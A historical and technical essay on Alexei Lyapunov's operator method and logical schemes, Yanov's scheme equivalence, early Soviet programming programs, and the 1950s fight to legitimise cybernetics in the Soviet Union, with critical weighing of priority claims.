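| 15 | Stop | $S$ |

Cell 50 holds a clean copy of the instruction in cell 12. The program can alter its own instructions because the machine stores them as numbers, like any other data. After $A_0$ and $O$, the sum is 0 and the address is 101. The loop then runs three times:

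| Pass | Sum after $A$ | Address after $F$ | Is $p$ true? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 102 | No | Back to $A$ |
| 2 | 4 + 7 = 11 | 103 | No | Back to $A$ |
| 3 | 11 + 9 = 20 | 104 | Yes | Stop |

Adding the ninety numbers in cells 101 to 190 requires only replacing 104 with 191 in the condition, so the logical scheme stays the same length.

Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann had introduced flow diagrams in the United States in 1947 for discussing general methods of programming, so the biographical essay overstates when it calls logical schemes the first language for this purpose. But Lyapunov's scheme is a formula rather than a drawing, so one can ask, as in algebra, which changes leave its meaning intact.

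### When two schemes are equivalent

The same logical scheme can stand for many programs. If $A$ means "print the number" instead of "add the number", the scheme above prints a list. In a 1962 article, Lyapunov treated a scheme as the class of programs obtained by giving its symbols different meanings. Two schemes are equivalent if they yield equivalent programs whatever their operators and conditions mean.

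Lyapunov posed the problems of finding an algorithm that decides whether any two schemes are equivalent and finding a complete set of rules for turning any scheme, step by step, into any equivalent scheme. His student Yuri Yanov solved both. The biographical essay mentions Yanov's solution after the 1962 article, but Yanov published it in 1957 and 1958, so Lyapunov must have posed the problems well before then.

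Yanov solved them for a restricted class, now known as Yanov schemes. A scheme of this kind has finitely many operators and finitely many conditions, each either true or false, and it specifies which conditions each operator may change. Two schemes are equivalent if they always carry out the same operators in the same order, however the conditions turn out. Take, for example,

$$p\uparrow^{1} A \downarrow^{1} p\uparrow^{2} B \downarrow^{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p\uparrow^{1} A\,B \downarrow^{1}$$

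The left-hand scheme tests $p$ before $A$ and again before $B$, while the right-hand one tests it only once. If $A$ cannot change $p$, the second test gives the same answer as the first, so the schemes are equivalent. If $A$ can change $p$, the schemes are not equivalent, because the left-hand one may carry out $A$ and then skip $B$.

An algorithm can decide such questions because a scheme's next step depends only on its current place and on which conditions are true. Two schemes running side by side therefore have only finitely many combinations of places and conditions. The algorithm can go through every combination they can reach and check whether their next operators ever differ. In 1964 the American computer scientist Joseph Rutledge showed that the problem amounts to comparing two finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states.

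This result is limited because Yanov's schemes contain no information about the data each operator uses. Setting $x$ to 1 and then $y$ to 2 has the same effect as setting them in the opposite order, but Yanov's definition treats the two orders as different. Schemes with several separate variables can express more of this information, but David Luckham, David Park and Michael Paterson proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide equivalence for all of them.

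### Programming programs

Turning a logical scheme into machine code is mostly routine. Someone has to allocate memory cells, write the instructions that change addresses, and replace the arrows with jumps. A computer can do this using what Soviet programmers of the 1950s called a programming program.

Eduard Lyubimsky and Sergei Kamynin wrote the first Soviet programming program, for the Strela computer, in 1954, and Lyubimsky presented it at Lyapunov's seminar on 5 November. A more advanced version for the Strela followed in 1955, and at about the same time a group that included Lyapunov's student Andrei Ershov wrote one for the BESM computer. These programs followed the operator method closely. The user supplied a coded logical scheme, and separate parts of the programming program handled arithmetic, logical conditions, address changes and memory allocation.

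Lyapunov was not the first in the world to have the idea of automatic programming or to work on translators, though the biographical essay credits him with the idea and calls him "unquestionably" the founder of the work. By 1951, Heinz Rutishauser in Zurich had worked out how a computer could translate algebraic formulas and loops into its own instructions, though he did not yet have a working translator. Grace Hopper's A-0 system, running on the American UNIVAC computer by 1952, assembled programs from ready-made subroutines and so did less than a modern compiler. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had a translator for algebraic formulas working on the Whirlwind computer by early 1954. John Backus's group at IBM issued its first description of FORTRAN on 10 November 1954, five days after Lyubimsky's talk, and delivered the compiler in 1957.

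The seminar's programme, which Lyapunova and colleagues reprint, shows that its members followed foreign work. They heard a report on Whirlwind and UNIVAC in October 1954 and spent two meetings on Rutishauser's dissertation in April 1955. By then the first Soviet programming program existed. It started from Lyapunov's schemes, whereas Rutishauser started from ordinary formulas. The Moscow group may well have arrived at the idea of such a program independently, though it was not the first to do so.

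Within the Soviet Union, the claim is much stronger. Lyapunov supplied the method that the first programming programs relied on, and he taught or gathered many of the people who wrote them. But Leonid Kantorovich was developing his own approach in Leningrad, and spoke about programming there at the seminar in December 1954. Lyapunov has the best claim to priority in the theory, because he and Yanov were looking for exact rules of equivalence between programs when most people working on automatic programming were still trying to get a translator to run.

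### Sets and algorithms

According to the biographical essay, Lyapunov had thought as early as the 1940s of applying the methods of descriptive set theory outside mathematics, but he needed computers to try it. Like those methods, the operator method builds complicated objects from simple ones by a few fixed rules.

In an essay on Luzin and Novikov, written in 1971, Lyapunov made a more precise comparison, between descriptive set theory and the theory of algorithms, which studies what any program can and cannot compute. He did not discuss his own programming method there. He wrote that descriptive set theory had in a sense prepared the ground for the theory of algorithms. In both subjects, mathematicians build ever more complicated classes of objects and trace how useful properties disappear from one class to the next. They also ask the same questions about these classes, such as whether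 a simpler set can separate two sets and whether a class stays the same under certain operations. He added that the theory of algorithms puts much stricter limits on constructions.

Lyapunov saw Novikov as the link between the two. In set theory, Novikov had helped find the boundary between the problems that classical methods can solve and those they cannot. Novikov then proved that no algorithm can solve the word problem for groups, which asks whether two expressions stand for the same element of a group. Lyapunov thought this changed the standing of the whole theory. Earlier unsolvable problems had seemed to him artificial curiosities, but this one came from ordinary algebra.

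Suslin's theorem, that a set is Borel if both it and its complement are A-sets, has a close parallel in the theory of algorithms. A set of whole numbers is enumerable if a program can list its members, and decidable if a program can tell whether any given number belongs to it. If a set and its complement are both enumerable, both are decidable. To check a number, one runs the two listing programs together and waits for the number to appear on one of the lists.

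Enumerable sets differ from A-sets in separation. A Borel set can always separate two disjoint A-sets, but a decidable set cannot always separate two disjoint enumerable sets. Consider the programs that print 0 when they receive their own text as input, and those that print 1. Suppose that a program $D$ separated them by answering 0 or 1 for every program, with 1 for the first kind and 0 for the second. If $D$ answers 1 when it receives its own text, it is of the second kind and should have answered 0. If it answers 0, it is of the first kind and should have answered 1, so no such $D$ can exist. In this respect, enumerable sets correspond more closely to CA-sets, since some disjoint CA-sets cannot be separated by any Borel set.

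## The founding of Soviet cybernetics and Lyapunov's view of thinking machines

### The press attacks

In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, in which he argued that control works on the same principles in machines and in living organisms. Soviet libraries kept the book in closed collections. Official Marxist philosophy taught that one cannot reduce the higher forms of matter, such as life and society, to the lower ones, and Wiener seemed to be doing that.

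The attacks began with a neighbouring subject, mathematical logic. In 1950 the journal *Voprosy filosofii* (Problems of Philosophy) published a harsh review of two translated logic textbooks, one by Alfred Tarski, and their editor, Sofya Yanovskaya, had to justify herself in the same issue. In December 1952 D. M. Troshin wrote in the magazine *Priroda* that cybernetics aimed to replace people with machines. In 1953 *Voprosy filosofii* published "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", signed only "Materialist". The 1954 edition of the *Short Philosophical Dictionary* defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience". Dmitri Pospelov, a computer scientist who witnessed the dispute, describes it in Pospelov and Fet (1998), *Очерки истории информатики в России*, a collection of documents and memoirs.

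Materialist accepted computers as very fast adding machines, which the socialist state needed, and objected only when people used them to explain nature and society. The armed forces wanted computers in any case, and many of the first defenders of cybernetics were officers who worked with them.

Lyapunov wrote a reply to Materialist with Anatoly Kitov, his former pupil at the Artillery Academy, and Sergei Sobolev, a full member of the Academy of Sciences who had done theoretical work for the atomic bomb. They took it to *Voprosy filosofii* itself. The editors did not argue but asked for permission from the party's Central Committee. Officials there thought the article timely and advised the three men to win support among scientists first.

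Lyapunov and Kitov therefore organized a lecture series that ran for about a year and a half at research institutes and universities. Colleagues from the military computing centre, including Igor Poletaev and Modest Haase-Rapoport, joined in. Pospelov heard Lyapunov speak at Moscow University in 1954. Philosophers and biologists attacked the talk so fiercely that the meeting needed two long breaks, during which the speakers settled some of the objections privately.

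### The talk of 24 June 1954

The transcript survives of one lecture Lyapunov gave at the Academy's Energy Institute, "On the Use of Mathematical Machines for Logical Purposes". He said that a computer could do in a day what would take dozens of people several months, and that this created the impression that it could think. He rejected this idea by comparing the computer to a lathe. Making nuts and bolts by hand would also take many people, yet nobody claims that a lathe replaces the brain. He argued that a computer does something sensible only because a person has thought beforehand and written the program.

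He then showed how much such a machine could do besides arithmetic. One example was checking the lifts in Moscow University's new tower, where the designers had to make sure that no combination of pressed buttons caused an accident. Each button can correspond to one binary digit, 1 if pressed and 0 if not. A program can then go through all the combinations and work out which circuits each one closes. With 20 buttons there are $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million, too many to check by hand.

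In his boldest example, Lyapunov said that a program could be given the axioms of Euclid's geometry and determine whether a statement follows from them, contradicts them or is independent of them. He saw only technical difficulties in the way, and thought the same was possible for any science with clearly stated axioms. He was right about elementary geometry, for which Tarski had published a suitable procedure in 1948. The general claim is false, because Alonzo Church had shown in 1936 that no procedure can decide every statement of whole-number arithmetic. Novikov was then completing his proof that the word problem for groups is also undecidable.

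Lyapunov did not think such a program would make the machine a scientist. He thought the creative work lay in finding a field's basic concepts and principles, which people have to do before anyone can formalize the field.

He spent the rest of the talk defending cybernetics. Its "rational kernel", he said, was the search for rules that solve a whole class of problems, together with the theory of control systems made of simple parts, such as a panel on which three buttons select any of eight devices. The same theory might help physiologists, because nerve fibres also either conduct an impulse or do not. He refused to extend it to society, because people are not elements with a small, fixed set of responses.

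Lyapunov also turned the critics' suspicions against them. He suggested that foreign enemies might have been deliberately attaching bad philosophy to new sciences so that Soviet scientists would reject them. If so, Troshin and Materialist had nearly been fooled. He offered no evidence for this, but the argument was useful because it let him defend the science without defending anything Western writers had said about it.

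### Objections and replies

The institute discussed the talk on 29 November 1954. Lyapunov began by calling his text unsatisfactory. He reported progress since June, including foreign experiments in machine translation and the first Soviet programming program. This program had cut a month's work on a program to three days of preparation and five minutes of machine time.

Viktor Taft, an electrical engineer, wanted to keep the technical disciplines and drop the word "cybernetics". He thought cybernetics began where Wiener applied the laws of machines to organisms and society, and that such analogies did harm even in engineering. His example was the sewing machine, whose inventors had failed for a long time because they tried to copy the movements of the hand. Lyapunov answered that new sciences arise precisely from new generalizations, but he did not address the sewing machine example, which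 was Taft's best point.

Eduard Meerovich asked what a "creative act" was, and whether multiplying 27 by 7 counted as one. Nikolai Lenov concluded from chess that machines could not in principle replace the brain. A simple program that looked three moves ahead needed 16 minutes per move and played very badly, and searching all possible games would take astronomically long. The computer designer Mikhail Kartsev objected that Lenov was confusing what was possible in principle with what the machines of the day could do.

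Kartsev also objected to the comparison with the lathe, since a computer takes over work that a human calculator does in his head, while a lathe takes over work that a turner does with his hands. He distinguished mental work that follows fixed rules, however complicated, from work that needs imagination. He thought machines would probably translate well one day but would never write a novel.

The most radical speaker was Murzin, who was probably a lieutenant colonel; little else is known about him. He thought people could build a thinking machine, though not by writing out its thoughts in advance. It would start unable to do anything, like a newborn child, and develop its own reflexes from what its sensors took in. The philosopher Nikolai Ovchinnikov replied that thought is a product of social history, so even an exact copy of the brain's processes would not capture the essence of thought.

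In his closing remarks Lyapunov gave up most of the lathe comparison. He said he had meant only that computers do not affect the choice between materialism and idealism. But he still held that machines could not produce anything qualitatively different from what people had put into them. His example was the Michelson experiment, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. He thought a machine might establish that the result contradicted classical physics, but he could not imagine it creating the new theory.

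### The 1955 article

"The Main Features of Cybernetics", by Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov, appeared in *Voprosy filosofii* in 1955. Later accounts name Kitov as the main author. The three defined cybernetics as a new scientific direction, a set of theories, hypotheses and points of view on control and communication in automatic machines and living organisms. They divided it into three parts:

1. information theory, mainly the statistical theory of processing and transmitting messages;
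2. the theory of electronic computers, understood as a theory of self-organizing logical processes similar to human thought;
3. the theory of automatic control, mainly of feedback, including the way the nervous system and sense organs work.

Information came first because control does not depend on the amount of energy in a signal. A telephone call can stop a factory. The authors measured information by the uncertainty that a message removes. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $P_1, \ldots, P_n$, the amount is

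$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} P_k \log_2 P_k$$

The result of a fair coin toss carries one unit of information, now called a bit. If the coin lands heads nine times out of ten, the result is easier to guess and carries about 0.47 bits on average.

In feedback, information runs in a closed loop. A regulator sends signals to the object it controls, receives signals about the object's state, and corrects its next commands. The authors saw the same loop in a thermostat-like device and in a person's arm, where the muscles and senses send the brain signals about the arm's position.

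They based their comparison of computers with the nervous system on the relay, a switch that is either on or off. A nerve cell, or neuron, is likewise either at rest or excited. It becomes excited when enough signals from other neurons reach it within a very short time, unless inhibiting connections prevent this, and afterwards it briefly cannot respond. They showed that networks of two-state elements can carry out any logical operation, using multiplication and a special addition in which $1+1=0$. They were wrong to add that "logical" addition, with $1+1=1$, would do just as well, because multiplication and logical addition amount to "and" and "or", and no combination of these produces "not".

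A computer could also imitate a conditioned reflex, using a program that responded to a signal more reliably the more often it came and "forgot" the response if the signal stopped. The authors expected physiologists to benefit most from this, because they could now experiment on models of thought as well as observe the brain.

They set firm limits to the comparison between the brain and the computer. The brain, they wrote, keeps working when individual cells die, while one faulty contact among hundreds of thousands can stop a computer. The brain also develops itself without end and creates new ideas, while a machine can imitate only single, narrow operations of thought in their simplest forms. They saw the machine as a tool with unlimited prospects that would never replace the brain, just as an excavator does not replace the hand. Most of this is assertion. The difference in reliability was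 real in 1955, but it came from the hardware of the day, and they gave no reason why a machine could never create anything.

The last part of the article defended Wiener, whom Soviet writers had accused of wanting machines to replace workers. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov replied that he had warned of the harm automation could do under capitalism, where money is the measure of everything and a new industrial revolution would make people of average ability superfluous. His solution was a society that valued human life for its own sake. Under socialism, they wrote, automation makes work easier and more productive. They attributed the danger entirely to who owned the machines and gave no warning about intelligent machines as such.

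Kolman's article "What Is Cybernetics?" came out in the same year, and a 1955 reprint of the philosophical dictionary dropped the entry on cybernetics. Readers knew that *Voprosy filosofii* expressed the official view, so the ban was effectively over. Czech mathematicians soon had a free translation, *Základní rysy kybernetiky* (Sobolev, Kitov and Ljapunov, 1956).

### What Lyapunov said on his own

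The printed article is a poor guide to what Lyapunov himself thought about machines, as the transcript of an editorial meeting in May 1955 shows. According to the draft, machines could imitate only narrow processes of thought "at this stage of their development". Mikhail Sidorov, a member of the editorial board, suggested cutting the quoted words because readers might conclude that later machines could replace people entirely. The editors also objected to a clause that traced the difference between brain and computer to the number of their elements. Neither passage appears in the published text.

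At the meeting Lyapunov went further than he had in November. He said that nobody could foresee future machines, so it was careless to declare that they could never perform creative acts. If a machine then performed one, people would say that Soviet ideology was worthless. His example was the discovery of non-Euclidean geometry. He argued that a machine that could vary Euclid's axioms and check which variations led to absurdity could arrive at the new geometry. Two of the editors asked whether it could do so only after a human had made the discovery. Lyapunov replied that the number of variations might be too large for a person to examine.

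Lyapunov thought that no machine could reproduce human consciousness as a whole. But he believed that for any single act of consciousness, such as a scientific discovery, people could probably build a machine to perform it, and he insisted that the achievement would then belong to people. Machines have since produced original mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...".

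Lyapunov returned to the question at his cybernetics seminar on 14 November 1955. He distinguished inborn reflexes, conditioned reflexes and "elementary extrapolation", the ability to predict something new from a few known cases. Machines already had the equivalent of inborn reflexes, and programs could model conditioned ones. He wanted to know whether extrapolation was merely a combination of conditioned reflexes.

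The biologist Leonid Krushinsky had tested dogs' ability to extrapolate. After a dog had eaten behind a screen, the experimenter hid the food in a box, out of the dog's sight, and carried the box to one side and a flat sheet of plywood, painted like the box, to the other. Of 36 responses, 23 were correct, 9 were wrong and 4 were failures to choose. Krushinsky concluded that the dogs in some sense grasped that a flat sheet cannot hold a bowl. Vladimir Uspensky, a student of Kolmogorov's, suggested that they might simply not distinguish the box from their bowl. Lyapunov left the matter open. He said one could model anything one could describe clearly, or at least model what it does, but nobody had yet described extrapolation clearly enough.

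### Genetics at the seminar

The same discussion led Lyapunov to heredity. He regarded the nervous system as a control system within an organism, and genes as a control system that acts between generations. He asked whether a single gene could govern a reflex. One could test this by crossing animals that react differently and checking whether their descendants divided in the proportions Gregor Mendel had found in peas.

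This was a risky subject in 1955. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had gotten Mendelian genetics banned from Soviet biology in 1948, and he kept much of his power until 1964. Cybernetics gave geneticists another forum, because they could present heredity as the storage and transmission of information. Lyapunov supported them openly, at his seminar and later in his journal.

### Control systems

The 1955 definition was a list of subjects with no stated connection between them. Kolmogorov saw this weakness, and in December 1956 he told Uspensky that cybernetics was a scientific direction and not a science. In his 1958 article for the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, he wrote that everything depended on whether control in machines and organisms had enough in common for one substantial theory. He thought it did, but he believed scientists had taken only the first steps towards such a theory.

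Lyapunov worked out a stricter definition of cybernetics with Sergei Yablonsky, a specialist in the mathematics of switching circuits. They presented it in 1961 and published it in 1963. They defined cybernetics as the study of control systems, which consist of elementary parts joined by definite rules. The macro-approach describes a system from outside, by the information that enters and leaves it. The micro-approach explains the system's behaviour by its parts and their connections. For the university lifts, the macro-approach would involve recording which buttons send which lift where, and the micro-approach would involve deriving this from the wiring diagram.

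Many systems are too complicated for such a derivation. Researchers can instead build a mathematical model, run it on a computer and observe what happens, so modelling takes the place that experiment has in physics. The definition suited Lyapunov's habits as a mathematician, because he could treat a nervous system or an animal population as he had treated programs.

Critics object that almost anything fits within cybernetics. A theory that covers lifts, nerve cells, heredity and the economy may be of little use to specialists in any of them, and Taft's sewing machine shows that a shared description need not lead to a good design. The later history of the name somewhat supports the critics. According to Pospelov, "applied mathematics" began to compete with "cybernetics" as the general name for the field, and "informatics" replaced it in the early 1980s.

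Cybernetics remained one of Lyapunov's main subjects until his death. Nothing in the account by Lyapunova and colleagues suggests that he lost faith in it, though a book of homage is unlikely to include such evidence.

### Seminar, journal and council

Lyapunov's cybernetics seminar at Moscow University began in the 1954–55 academic year and met 141 times. Mathematicians, physiologists, linguists and management specialists attended, and Pospelov calls it the first truly interdisciplinary seminar in Soviet science. Lyapunova and colleagues say it ran from 1954 to 1964. This is more plausible than Pospelov's claim that it continued until Lyapunov's death in 1973, since Lyapunov had left Moscow by 1964.

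In 1958 he launched *Problemy kibernetiki* (Problems of Cybernetics), a series that reached 41 volumes. Wiener's book came out in Russian that same year, ten years after the original and without the passages that readers could take as criticism of the Soviet system. In 1959 the Academy set up a Scientific Council on Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an admiral who had been deputy minister of defence for radio-electronics until 1957. Berg knew how to get things done in the Soviet bureaucracy, and Pospelov credits him with the institutions that supported the new field.

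Lyapunov held a post in Novosibirsk from 1961 and moved there early in 1962 at the invitation of the Academy's Siberian Branch. He created a cybernetics division at the Institute of Mathematics and set up university departments of mathematical analysis and theoretical cybernetics. He also helped found a boarding school for pupils gifted in physics and mathematics, and newspapers joked that boys were now running away to join him.

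### The title of founder

The Academy elected Lyapunov a corresponding member in 1964, but he never became a full member. In 1996 the IEEE Computer Society, an international association of computer professionals, posthumously awarded him its Computer Pioneer medal. Lyapunova and colleagues give the award's wording as "Founder of the Soviet Cybernetics and Programming".

Kitov deserves at least as much credit as Lyapunov for the campaign that ended the ban. If the later accounts are right, he wrote most of the article that made cybernetics respectable, and he defended it before the editors as firmly as Lyapunov did. Sobolev was the only academician among the three authors, and his name gave the article an authority that Kitov, a colonel, and Lyapunov, a professor, could not have given it. Berg joined after the argument was won, but he had the rank to turn a group of enthusiasts into a nationally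 organized field.

Lyapunov's claim to be called the founder of Soviet cybernetics is strongest for his role in its research. He ran the seminar where the field took shape, edited its main publication and, with Yablonsky, tried to define exactly what it studied. He also brought in biologists and linguists who would otherwise have had little reason to talk to programmers. The description is fair for that work, although he was not the first Soviet scientist to take up Wiener's ideas and did not establish them alone.
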